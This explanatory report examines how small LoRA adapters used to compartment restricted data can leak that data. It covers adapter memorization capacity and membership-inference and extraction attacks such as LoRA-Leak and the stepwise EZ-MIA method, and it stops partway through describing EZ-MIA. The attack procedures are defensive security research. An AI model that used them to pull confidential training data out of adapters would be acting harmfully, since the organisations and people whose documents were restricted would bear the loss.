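# Data leakage and theft risk of small adapters that hold compartmented knowledge

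## What is a compartment adapter, and what could leak from it?

A compartment adapter is a small file of trained weights that adapts a shared language model to one restricted body of data. An organisation that already separates its documents by access right can train one adapter for each group of documents and load it only for people entitled to see that group. This keeps the restricted information out of answers given to anyone else. However, the organisation must also guard the adapter itself, because training leaves traces of the documents in the file. Someone who queries the adapted model or copies the file may be able to recover part of the documents.

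Suppose a laboratory has three research projects, on a battery electrolyte, an industrial catalyst and a medical sensor. Each project has notebooks, draft papers, test results and code that only its own staff may open. Each project's data is a compartment. The laboratory runs one open language model on its own server and trains one adapter per project. When a chemist on the electrolyte project asks a question, the server loads the electrolyte adapter. If a colleague on the sensor project asks the same question, the same model answers with the sensor adapter.

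### How an adapter changes a model

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It does this with its weights, large matrices of numbers that the developer set in a long first training on general text. The result is the base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower collection, such as the electrolyte notebooks. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so the laboratory would end up with three complete models.

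Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which is now the most common kind of adapter. They guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough for two thin matrices to express. So they froze each chosen weight matrix W and trained two new matrices, A and B, beside it. In the notation of Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, the adapted model replaces W by

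W + (a/r)BA

If W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, then A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and their product BA has the same shape as W. Here r is the rank and a is a fixed scale. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the product is zero at first and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base. Any difference the adapter makes after training therefore comes from training on the compartment's data.

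The saving comes from the shapes. A full update of W would change d_in × d_out numbers, while the adapter needs only r(d_in + d_out). For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is 131,072 parameters at rank 16 against 16.8 million, or one in 128. Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, has seven such matrices in each of its 32 layers:

| Matrices in one layer | Inputs and outputs | Weights in each | Rank-16 adapter parameters for each |
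|---|---|---|---|
| Query, attention output | 4,096 and 4,096 | 16.8 million | 131,072 |
| Key, value | 4,096 and 1,024 | 4.2 million | 81,920 |
| Gate, up, down | 4,096 and 14,336 (reversed for down) | 58.7 million | 294,912 |
| All seven together | | 218.1 million | 1,310,720 |

The adapter has 41,943,040 parameters across the model's 32 layers. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, trained an adapter of the same shape and reports the same count, about 0.6 percent of the model's parameters. *L1RA* (2025) also lists 41.94 million for Llama 3 8B. At two bytes per parameter, the file is about 84 MB, compared with about 14.5 GB for the base model. The laboratory's three adapters together would take up about 250 MB.

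Doubling an adapter's rank doubles its file size, and adapting fewer matrices shrinks it. Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, at rank 4, which cut what they had to save per task from 350 GB to 35 MB. They calculated that a hundred adapted versions need about 354 GB, including the base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

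An operator can also add (a/r)BA to W once and save the sum as a merged variant, a complete model that is as large as the base and needs no separate adapter file. The laboratory would then need 14.5 GB per project again, which is a reason to keep the adapters separate and swap them on the server.

### Why organisations train one adapter per compartment

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) explains why fine-tuning one model on everything, instead of using separate adapters, breaks access control. The weights then mix material from every silo, and anyone who can query the model may be able to extract material from any of them. An operator can reduce this risk somewhat by instructing the model to withhold certain subjects from certain people, but users can override such instructions with cleverly built prompts.

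Their remedy starts from the security domain, which they define as "a collection of data records that require identical credentials for access". Files that share a group in an access control list are one example. A compartment is the same thing. In their basic design, Activate, each domain has exactly one LoRA adapter. Every training batch comes from a single domain and updates only that domain's adapter. When a question arrives, the system around the model checks the user's credentials, attaches the permitted domain to the question and switches on the matching adapter. The user never handles that label. The authors can therefore prove that an answer draws only on the base model and on weights trained on data the user may see, provided nobody tampers with the credentials. (People with several access rights need a combination of adapters, the setting that *PermDoRA* (2026) studies.)

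The proof covers the routing. Jayaraman and colleagues also used public datasets to test whether the adapters separate knowledge. In one test, they asked the model questions from one domain, first with that domain's adapter and then with another's. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that they split into ten domains, the share of exactly correct answers differed by up to about 0.5. So the adapters had learned specific facts, and those facts stayed in the adapters for their own domains.

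In a second test, the auditor switches on one domain's adapter and tries to tell that domain's training records from those of another domain. The better this works, the higher the access-control score, since success means that the domains are distinct. But an outsider who obtained the adapter could use the same kind of signal to learn what the organisation had trained it on, so a high score also points to a greater risk of leakage.

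In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed a similar scheme and gave two further reasons for it. If an organisation loses the right to keep a document, it can retrain only the adapter that used it. It can also put new material into a new adapter, so that later training does not overwrite what earlier training stored. They tested access control with pages from 21 websites, treating each site as a restricted group. They gave the model the first half of a page it had trained on and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. With Mistral 7B as the base model, perplexity was 1.9 when the system could pick from all the adapters and 28.2 when it could not use that site's adapter.

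That gap shows that the access control worked. It also shows how closely an adapter can follow its training text, since a perplexity of 1.9 leaves little uncertainty about the next word. The adapters in this experiment were large (rank 64) and were trained on the data for ten passes, so a laboratory that trains smaller adapters or uses fewer passes should expect a weaker effect. Still, Fleshman and colleagues rightly conclude that an adapter inherits the access categories of its data, so the laboratory should guard its 84 MB electrolyte file as it guards the electrolyte notebooks.

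Newer designs keep the same basic idea. *AC-LoRA* maintains separate adapters for permissioned datasets in a company chatbot. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, which uses a single special token at the start of the prompt as a secret key. A small network reads the model's internal state at that position and selects one adapter. Because the model processes text from left to right, nothing a user types after the key can change the selection. A valid key selects an adapter trained on the raw data, and a missing or wrong key selects one trained on a cleaned version. LOCKET's adapters separate levels of disclosure, while the laboratory's separate projects, but the routing would work for either. Shaaban and Elmahallawy say adapters appeal to operators because they are small, are easy to version and replace, and confine the sensitive knowledge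 to identifiable files. If a key leaks, the operator can revoke it without retraining the adapters.

LOCKET's threat model is narrower than the laboratory's concerns. It covers outsiders who send prompts and read replies, but not people who can see the adapter's weights or authorised insiders who misuse their access. The key determines which adapter the server switches on but doesn't encrypt the file, so a thief who copied the raw-data adapter could load it on their own computer without the key.

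Giving each role its own adapter has another drawback. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that computation and upkeep then grow with the number of roles. This is no burden for three projects, but an organisation with thousands of distinct access groups would have to weigh it more carefully.

### Four things that can leak

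"Leakage" covers several different losses, and an adapter can suffer one without the others.

The least serious thing that could leak, on its face, is the fact that a particular document was in the training data. An attack that tests for this is called membership inference. The attacker must already have the text, or a good guess at it, so the attack reveals no new wording, but it can still do harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), gives the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where being in the dataset discloses the diagnosis. A rival of the laboratory who holds a leaked supplier report might want to know whether the electrolyte project used it.

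An adapter can also leak the wording of its training data through data extraction, an attack that makes a model produce text it was trained on. The attacker may need only a likely opening phrase to recover a passage from a notebook, a password in a script or a patient's name. NIST notes that membership inference can be a building block for extraction, because it helps an attacker distinguish real training text from text that is merely plausible.

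An adapter can leak facts and methods without repeating any of the original wording. If the electrolyte adapter answers that a certain additive works best at 2 percent, it has revealed the secret, even if no sentence in the notebooks is worded that way. A check that searches the output for copied strings would find nothing. This kind of leak is also the hardest to prevent by design, because the laboratory built the adapter to answer such questions and can at best control who gets the answers.

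Hosen's student-advice adapter is a small example of accidental leakage. A check of its answers against outside sources found four confident factual errors, while the base model made none on the same prompts. Hosen then found all four errors in the training data, which another language model had written. Because the claims were false and the base model didn't make them, the adapter probably picked them up from that data. There were only four cases and nobody was attacking the system, but the prompts were ordinary questions.

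Last, the subject of the compartment could leak. The laboratory may not want anyone to know that it works on catalysts. NIST's nearest category is property inference, in which an attacker learns something general about a training set, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute, but not the contents of any single record. A careless file name can also reveal the subject without an attack.

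### Four attackers

How much of this an attacker can obtain depends first on what they can see. The usual labels for attackers are inconsistent, so it is clearer to describe them by what they have access to. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) calls an attacker who sees token probabilities "gray-box", while *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) calls the same access "black-box". NIST's "white-box" attacker already knows the training data, so the label doesn't fit an attacker who is trying to steal that data.

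The weakest attacker sees only the adapter's answers. In the laboratory, this could be someone using a stolen login, or a member of the sensor project whose questions reach the electrolyte adapter through a routing mistake. It could also be a contractor or software agent allowed to query the adapter but not to open the notebooks. An attacker like this has to go through the server, which can limit the number of questions and log them.

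The next attacker also sees token probabilities, which the model uses to pick each word. Training raises the probability of the training text, so an attacker can take a candidate document, average the logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token, and treat a high average as a sign that the document was in the training data. Many commercial services return only text, or the probabilities of just the few most likely tokens. The laboratory runs its own server, so it can decide whether to return token probabilities.

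Withholding the probabilities gives only limited protection, because an attacker can estimate them. Niu and colleagues feed the model the opening of a text, sample the next word many times and count how often the true word, or one close to it in meaning, comes up. They repeat this for each following word. With ten samples per word, their method identified on average 42 percent of the training texts in tests on three commercial models, while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the other texts. They score each text in three different contexts, so a 32-word passage takes about 960 queries, a pattern that a watchful operator could notice.

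They targeted the models' original training data, not an adapter, and the success rate may overstate how well the method works. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests on original training data often take the "unseen" texts from after the model's cut-off date, so a method can score well by distinguishing older writing from newer. But the technique needs only text from the server, and would work the same way on an adapted model.

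An attacker who holds both the adapter and the base model is in a much stronger position. Ran and colleagues assume this case, with an attacker who does not know the training settings or even what field the data came from. The base model is usually easy to get. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so its metadata normally names that model, and anyone can download a public one. The attacker can then run everything on their own hardware, without query logs or limits, and read exact probabilities and internal values that no ordinary service returns. They can also run the same document through the model with and without the adapter. A famous quotation gets a high probability either way, but a page of the electrolyte notebooks should become much more probable with the adapter on, and that difference points to the compartment's own data.

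The fourth attacker has only the adapter, perhaps because the laboratory's base model is private or the metadata is missing. This attacker cannot run the model to ask it questions or prompt it for text, but the weights still carry information. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to analyze an adapter's matrices alone, without the base model or the training data. It classified adapters' attributes and predicted their performance, with strong results on collections of language and image adapters. Guessing a secret project's subject from a stolen file is harder than sorting adapters from a known collection. But the subject is the secret most exposed to this attacker, and it may be the one that matters if the project's existence is confidential.

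## How much of its training data can an adapter store?

A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has room for roughly 10 MB of fully compressed data, enough for thousands of long research memos. A compartment adapter's small size therefore does little to protect the documents it was trained on, unless the compartment is very large. How much of the available room training fills depends heavily on how often a text recurs in the training data and on the training method.

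### Counting memorized bits

The 10 MB estimate comes from Tan and colleagues, who measured storage through compression. A language model can compress text because arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can use the model's next-token probabilities to give likely tokens shorter codes than unlikely ones. If the model gives a text x the probability p(x), the text takes −log₂ p(x) bits, which is its codelength. Training on a text raises its probability and so shortens its code.

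To count how much of that saving is storage, one needs a reference point. Let Q be the distribution that produced the text. A model with no information about x needs at least −log₂ Q(x) bits on average to encode it, and Tan and colleagues count whatever the trained model saves below that figure:

m(x) = max(0, −log₂ Q(x) − codelength of x)

These are the memorized bits of x. Adding them up over all the training texts gives the total for the adapter.

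With ordinary text, nobody knows how much of a model's improvement comes from storing the text. A model may get better at predicting the electrolyte notebooks because it has stored them, or because it has learned how chemists write, which would help with any chemistry text. Similarly, a model that gives the correct value of 2 to the power of 100 may have stored the answer or worked it out, an example from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). To isolate storage, the researchers trained models on random tokens. Random sequences have no patterns to learn and don't help predict one another, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored some of them.

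Tan and colleagues applied the same approach to adapters. They drew each token with equal probability from a set of 2,048, so one token carries 11 bits and a 64-token sequence carries 704. If the adapted model can encode a training sequence in 104 bits, the adapter has stored the other 600. As a check, they scored 1,024 random sequences left out of training and measured less than 0.25 memorized bits in each, so the adapters had stored the particular sequences they were trained on.

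They then trained the same adapter on larger and larger sets of sequences until the total stopped growing. The highest total is the adapter's capacity, and dividing it by the number of trained parameters allows comparison across adapters.

The formula tends to undercount what an adapter has stored. A pretrained model has been trained mostly on language, so it predicts random tokens worse than a blind guess would. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with half a billion parameters, needs 1,068 bits on average to encode a random 704-bit sequence. An adapter on that model has to remove the extra 364 bits before the formula counts anything, so a partly learned sequence can score zero.

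### Bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues found that whole models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small GPT-style models from scratch for a million steps each. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision added no capacity.

Tan and colleagues ran their longest experiments on a 2.2-million-parameter model that they had first trained on Wikipedia articles. They adapted matrices in its attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and in its MLP (or feed-forward) layers, which transform the model's internal state at each position separately.

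| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | After 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
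| Adapter on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |

The result for the whole model is close to what Morris and colleagues found at the same precision, which suggests that the method works. The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, which is less than full fine-tuning, though only slightly less at rank 16. All these measurements are lower bounds, because they were still rising by 2 to 7 percent each time the training time doubled.

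On larger pretrained models, Tan and colleagues trained for a much shorter time, mostly with rank-1 adapters across all layers. The 550,000-parameter adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 98 percent of the bits in 800 sequences, 93 percent in 1,600 and 54 percent in 3,200. The last result equals 2.22 bits per parameter, and training four times as long raised it to 2.53. On Qwen2.5-1.5B the figure was 2.00 and also still rising. They tested no larger models, so applying these numbers to a 7-billion-parameter model is an extrapolation.

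The figure also depends on what the model has to memorize. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar test with random labels instead of random sequences and reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter. It seems best to treat 2 bits per parameter as a rough working value that could be off by a factor of two or three.

#### Placement

An adapter on MLP layers stores more than one of the same size on attention layers. It stored about 50 percent more on the small model and more than four times as much on Qwen2.5-0.5B (2.27 bits per parameter against 0.53). The attention adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B was sensitive to the learning rate, so better settings might narrow that gap. Tan and colleagues suggest that MLP adapters store more because they change the model's state at a position directly, while attention adapters act through averages over earlier positions.

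Experiments on ordinary training data gave similar results. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared the two placements on Llama 3.1 8B with about 250 million adapter parameters each, and the attention-only adapter learned clearly less. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* that adapters on MLP layers and on early layers memorize more. Operators who follow the usual advice to adapt the MLP layers for better accuracy therefore also give the adapter more capacity to store their data. About two thirds of the parameters in the laboratory's rank-16 adapter are in MLP layers.

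#### Rank

Tan and colleagues found that the total amount their adapters stored grew slightly faster than the parameter count between rank 1 and rank 16, roughly as the rank to the power of 1.13.

Back and colleagues found the opposite for efficiency. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on two 8-billion-parameter models to memorize invented phone numbers and altered facts. Higher-rank adapters stored more in total, but the amount stored per parameter peaked at low ranks and then fell. They measured capacity differently, as the largest dataset on which accuracy stays above a threshold. Their datasets also stopped at 20,000 tokens, so the biggest adapters may not have reached their full capacity. That could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the benefit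 of a higher rank levels off when the aim is to teach a model new knowledge.

#### The base model

An adapter can store arbitrary data without relying on anything the base model has learned, so an operator can't count on a weaker base model to limit how much an adapter stores. Tan and colleagues first found that a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a model with random, untrained weights, against 2.80 on a model trained on Wikipedia. They traced most of the difference to the scale of the untrained model's outputs, which was so small that no token could reach a probability above about 2 percent. When they let training adjust one extra number that multiplies the outputs, the adapter on the untrained model stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the adapter on the pretrained model.

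### How many memos fit in one adapter

A rank-16 adapter on all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. Tan and colleagues estimate that it can hold about 80 million bits, or 10 MB, at 2 bits per parameter. That is about an eighth of the size of the 84 MB file.

Those 10 MB refer to data that cannot be compressed, but a research memo compresses very well. A 10,000-word memo by a chemist on the electrolyte project would be 60,000 bytes of plain text, at six characters per word including the space. The base model can already predict most of that text, such as the grammar, common phrases and textbook chemistry, so the adapter only has to supply what the base model cannot predict.

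*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how large that part is for text the models were unlikely to have seen. It tested how far 80 base models could compress documents published in July 2026. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters reduced computer science papers to between 6.8 and 7.4 percent of their original size, and Python code to between 4.5 and 5.5 percent. At 7 percent, the memo comes to 4,200 bytes, or 33,600 bits. Storing it at 2 bits per parameter takes 16,800 parameters, about one in 2,500 of the adapter's total.

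The same calculation works for smaller adapters on the same model:

| Adapter | Parameters | Assumed bits per parameter | Room | 10,000-word memos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16, all layers | 41.9 million | 2 | 10.5 MB | about 2,500 |
| Rank 16, attention layers only | 13.6 million | 0.53 | 0.9 MB | about 215 |
| Rank 1, all layers | 2.6 million | 2 | 0.66 MB | about 155 |

The table assumes that an adapter can store the unpredictable part of a real text as efficiently as it stores random tokens. Nobody has shown this directly, but *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) provides some support. In it, Xu, Hong and colleagues replaced varying shares of a natural passage's tokens, from none to all, with random ones. Adapters memorized the mostly natural versions more easily, and weak spots appeared only in longer passages.

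The memo's size in bits is also uncertain. Thinking Machines estimates that typical language model training data contains around 1 bit per token, which would make the memo about 13,000 bits, less than half the estimate above. A memo full of measurements would contain more, because a base model cannot predict the digits. The laboratory can add up the training loss over the first pass through its own documents to get what Thinking Machines describes as an upper bound on the bits needed to memorize them all.

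None of this changes the conclusion for a project-sized compartment. If the electrolyte project has produced the equivalent of 300 such memos, or 3 million words, its adapter has about eight times the room it needs to store them all. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, it would have more than enough room. Capacity would start to limit storage at around 25 million words, and a company's whole email archive might be that large. Short secrets take up almost no room. A random 20-character password drawn from 64 possible symbols carries 120 bits and needs about 60 parameters.

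Dividing data into compartments gives each adapter fewer documents to store, which leaves more capacity for each document. Morris and colleagues found that models with enough capacity memorize small datasets completely, while larger datasets push a model to learn general patterns instead. Dividing the data also doesn't reduce the total amount the adapters can store. Back and colleagues found that 64,000 tokens of phone numbers exceeded the capacity of one large adapter, but several small adapters with the same total number of parameters stayed accurate, as long as the system always chose the right one for each question.

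All these figures are upper limits, however. Tan and colleagues reached them by training on the same data hundreds of times (320 times for the largest successful set on Qwen2.5-0.5B), and the laboratory would probably use far fewer passes.

### What adapters store from real facts

Studies with factual questions show how much an adapter learns in more ordinary training. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, generated questions from DBpedia, a public database of facts, and kept those that Llama 3.1 8B never answered correctly. They then trained rank-1 adapters on the model's MLP layers with up to 3,000 of these facts, making ten passes over the data. The adapted model learned all the facts when trained on 500 and 98 percent when trained on 3,000.

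An adapter of that shape has about 1.8 million parameters, or some 590 for each of the 3,000 facts. A short answer should need far fewer, so limited capacity is probably not why the adapter missed the last 2 percent. When Pletenev and colleagues mixed in ten already known facts for every new one, the adapter learned only 48 percent of the 3,000, but they also attribute this drop to slower learning, which made ten passes too few, rather than to a lack of capacity. When they added ten paraphrases of each question instead, it learned 99 percent. A project's notebooks, drafts and reports tend to state the same finding in many ways, so they may supply such paraphrases even if no one intended it.

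The form of the training text also affects how well an adapter answers questions about it. Back and colleagues trained adapters on the introductions of 15 recent research papers and had another model grade their answers to questions about the papers from 0 to 10. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 3.2 after training on the original text and 5.9 after training on questions and answers generated from it. With Qwen3-8B the difference was smaller, at 4.6 against 5.4. A laboratory that turns its notebooks into questions and answers would get a more useful adapter, but also one that reveals facts more readily to anybody who asks. An adapter trained on the original text may have stored much of it despite the low score, because an adapter can follow its training text closely, as those of Fleshman and colleagues did, and may still do poorly at questions about it.

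Storing more facts in an adapter reduces the model's general ability. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) describes a trade-off in which higher-rank adapters learn more new facts than low-rank ones but disturb the model's other abilities. Pletenev and colleagues likewise saw scores on general benchmarks fall, and their adapted models became less likely to decline a question. An operator who keeps the adapter small to protect general performance will therefore tend to store fewer facts, although the rank-1 results suggest that small adapters still hold thousands.

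### Planted secrets and the choice of training method

Tan and colleagues measured how much an adapter stores during ordinary training by hiding random secrets in the training set and counting the bits that ended up in the adapter. They trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters for the chat version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, making three passes over 2,000 training prompts, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

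Most of the prompts showed a made-up personnel record and asked for one of its fields, so the model could read the answer from the prompt. Other prompts asked questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", where the secret answer appeared only in the training target. Eighteen secrets had two digits (6.6 bits each) and appeared 4, 16 or 64 times each. Another 36 had eight digits (26.4 bits each) and appeared 1, 4 or 16 times each.

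The researchers trained the adapter with two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on documents, each step raises the probability of the exact answer in the training data. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method, the model trains only on its own answers. It produces eight answers to each prompt, and a program gives a reward of 1 to those that match the target and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

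Both methods reached 100 percent accuracy on the ordinary record questions, but only supervised fine-tuning stored the secrets:

| Secret | Times in the training set | Bits stored by supervised fine-tuning | Bits stored by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits (6.6 bits) | 4 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Two digits | 16 or 64 | almost all | 0 |
| Eight digits (26.4 bits) | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Eight digits | 4 | 18.9 | 0 |
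| Eight digits | 16 | 23.8 | 0 |

Overall, supervised fine-tuning stored 92 percent of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60 percent of those in the eight-digit ones. An eight-digit number that appeared once still has about 22 bits of uncertainty, comparable to a choice among 4 million equally likely numbers. After four appearances, the uncertainty is comparable to a choice among about 180 numbers, and after 16, about six. These are averages, and individual secrets will vary, but they show that a few repetitions, as when someone copies a password into a dozen scripts, can take an adapter from storing little of a secret to storing nearly all of it.

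GRPO stored nothing because it can only reinforce answers that the model produces. It compares each answer's reward with the average for that prompt, so if all eight answers are wrong and receive the same reward, nothing pushes the model toward the secret. The model never produced any of the eight-digit numbers during training. For each two-digit secret planted 64 times, it made 1,536 attempts and was right between 0 and 10 times. The secret with 10 correct answers became slightly more likely, and its codelength fell by 0.48 bits. But the average codelength was still 8.9 bits, above the 6.6 bits of a blind guess among two-digit codes, because the model also gave some probability to other kinds of answers. Under supervised fine-tuning, the same secrets ended at 0.03 bits or less.

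Thinking Machines gives a more general version of this argument. Every token of a supervised answer carries information, while a single reward at the end of an attempt carries roughly one bit, however long the attempt. If the model never earns a reward, the attempts carry no information.

The one-bit limit does not stop GRPO from storing answers that the model already produces often. In a second task, three-digit addition, the base model was right 77 percent of the time before training. Tan and colleagues measured how much better the adapters compressed answers they had trained on than answers they had not, then subtracted the same gap for adapters trained on other sums. Supervised fine-tuning had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and GRPO about 57, at nearly the same accuracy. Both totals are tiny, at about a tenth of a bit per example or less. Supervised training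 seems to store little about answers that the base model can mostly predict, but a great deal about answers it cannot predict, such as most secrets.

GRPO is still not an easy way to build a safe compartment adapter. The electrolyte adapter is useful because it supplies facts that the base model would not have guessed, and GRPO would fail to teach those facts because the model would not guess them. A membership attack can also still reveal whether a particular prompt was used in training, a risk that *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) tries to limit. The experiment covers one small model with an all-or-nothing reward. GRPO might store more with longer training, or with a reward that gives partial credit for the first few correct digits.

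### Stored bits and recited text

Memorized bits measure how much an adapter stores, but an attacker may not be able to extract all of it as readable text. Xu and colleagues studied adapters on two 8-billion-parameter models and found that the reduction in average loss on a memorized text grows as a power of the adapter's rank and shrinks as a power of the text's length. Yet in many of their runs, the average loss was close to zero and the model still got almost none of the text right when generating it.

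A single weak token can break a recitation, even when the average probability of the correct tokens is high. Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. A correct token with a probability above 0.5 is certain to be chosen, since no other token can be more probable. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 at every position in a 1,000-token passage will therefore recite it perfectly. If that probability drops to 0.3 at one position and a wrong token has 0.6, the average barely changes, but the model writes the wrong token and continues from the altered text. In their tests, the first such weak position closely predicted where the recitation broke down, and some weak positions persisted even at high ranks.

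A failed recitation is therefore weak evidence that a passage is safe, because the adapter may have stored almost all the rest of it. An attacker who holds the adapter and the base model could look for positions where two tokens are about equally likely and try both. Xu and colleagues did not test this attack, and their threshold applies only to greedy decoding.

A model can store too little of a text to recite it and still reveal that the text was in its training data. Morris and colleagues trained models on short pieces of web text, then tried to extract the pieces and to tell which ones had been in the training data. In some cases, they couldn't extract any of the pieces but could identify the training texts almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 where random guessing scores 0.5.

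## Can an attacker tell whether a document was used to train an adapter?

An attacker who can compare the adapted model with its base model can usually identify some of the texts used to train the adapter. In tests on adapters for models with 7 billion parameters or more, attacks published in 2026 found between about 3 and 85 percent of the training passages while wrongly flagging 1 percent of other passages. Whether this helps a thief depends largely on how many candidate documents they have to sort through.

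### Loss thresholds and how to measure an attack

In a membership inference attack, the attacker scores each candidate text and flags it as likely training data if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the text's tokens. The attacker flags texts with a low loss.

But loss also depends on how predictable a text is. A safety notice in standard wording has a low loss whether or not the laboratory trained on it, and a page of voltage readings may have a high loss even after training. Ran and colleagues tested a plain loss threshold on an adapter for Llama-2 7B and found that it did little better than guessing on chat conversations.

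A lenient threshold catches more training texts but also flags more texts that were never used in training. Researchers often summarise an attack's performance across all thresholds with one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text that wasn't used in training. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

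An attacker who means to act on the results needs few false alarms, which AUC does not measure directly. A more direct measure is the true positive rate at a 1 percent false positive rate. This is the share of training texts the attack flags when its threshold is set to flag only 1 percent of texts that were not used in training. Guessing gives 1 percent.

An attack can have a high AUC and still identify few training texts at a low false positive rate. Lu, Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on medical questions and ran one attack on it (*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, 2025). The attack's AUC was 0.870, which means it usually ranked training texts above others, but at a 1 percent false positive rate it found just 1.2 percent of them.

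### Comparison with the base model

An attacker can correct for predictable text by measuring how much training changed the loss:

score(x) = loss of the base model on x − loss of the adapted model on x

Suppose the safety notice has a loss of 1.0 under the base model and 0.9 with the electrolyte adapter on, while a notebook page goes from 3.2 to 2.1. An attacker using a loss threshold would pick the notice, because 0.9 is lower than 2.1. If the attacker instead compared each document's loss with and without the adapter, they would pick the notebook page, whose loss fell by 1.1 rather than 0.1.

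With many other models, an attacker has to build something to compare the model with, often by training several extra models on similar data. With an adapter, the attacker can skip that work by switching the adapter off, which leaves exactly the model that existed before the adapter was trained.

Ran and colleagues tried other comparison models, including one trained on similar news and one trained on the target's own output. The base model generally worked better and required no extra training. Comparison with an earlier version also helps with diffusion language models, which fill in many masked tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) reached AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 on two such models by comparing them with their earlier versions, but only 0.609 and 0.638 without the comparison.

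An attacker with inside material might do even better. Lu and colleagues also trained a comparison model on held-out texts from the same source as the target's training data, and its AUC was higher than the base model's in all nine of their tests. A former member of the electrolyte project who kept some old reports could try this.

### Fifteen attacks on adapters

In LoRA-Leak, the broadest of these tests, Ran and colleagues used ten existing attacks and five that they improved by adding the comparison with the base model. They trained rank-4 adapters on all the linear layers of three models, with three passes over 8,000 to 10,000 items of news (AG News), chat conversations (OAsst) or medical exam questions (MedQA). Their attacker holds the weights and can therefore also use gradients, which show how each weight would change if training continued. For each adapter, they tested the attacks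 on 512 training texts and 512 other texts from the same source.

These are the AUCs for two of the attacks on Llama-2 7B:

| Attack | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.648 | 0.530 | 0.600 |
| Loss compared with the base model | 0.705 | 0.583 | 0.609 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.735 | 0.687 | 0.689 |
| Min-K%++ compared with the base model | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |

Min-K%++ uses only the least likely tokens in a text. For each one, it measures how far the true token's log-probability is from the average over all the tokens the model could have chosen, relative to their spread. When it also used the base model, it was the best of the fifteen attacks on all three datasets. The attacks worked less well on the smaller models, where the best AUC on AG News was 0.721 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.603 for GPT-2 XL.

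More training made every attack stronger. After ten passes, the best AUC came close to 1, especially with Llama-2. By then the adapters had begun to do worse on new texts, so Ran and colleagues consider three passes more representative of real use. But some people train for ten passes, as Fleshman and colleagues did. Ran and colleagues lowered the risk with certain training settings, such as a high dropout rate.

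Since they report only AUC, their results leave open how many training texts an attacker could identify with few false alarms.

### EZ-MIA and the tokens the model gets wrong

Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, measured exactly that with a new attack, EZ-MIA. It works in four steps:

1. Run the candidate text through the adapted model and the base model, and record the log-probability that each gives to every correct token.
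2. Keep only the positions where the adapted model's first choice is wrong.
3. At each of these positions, subtract the base model's log-probability from the adapted model's. Add up all the increases to get P, and add up the sizes of all the decreases to get N.
4. Flag the text if the ratio P/N is above the threshold.

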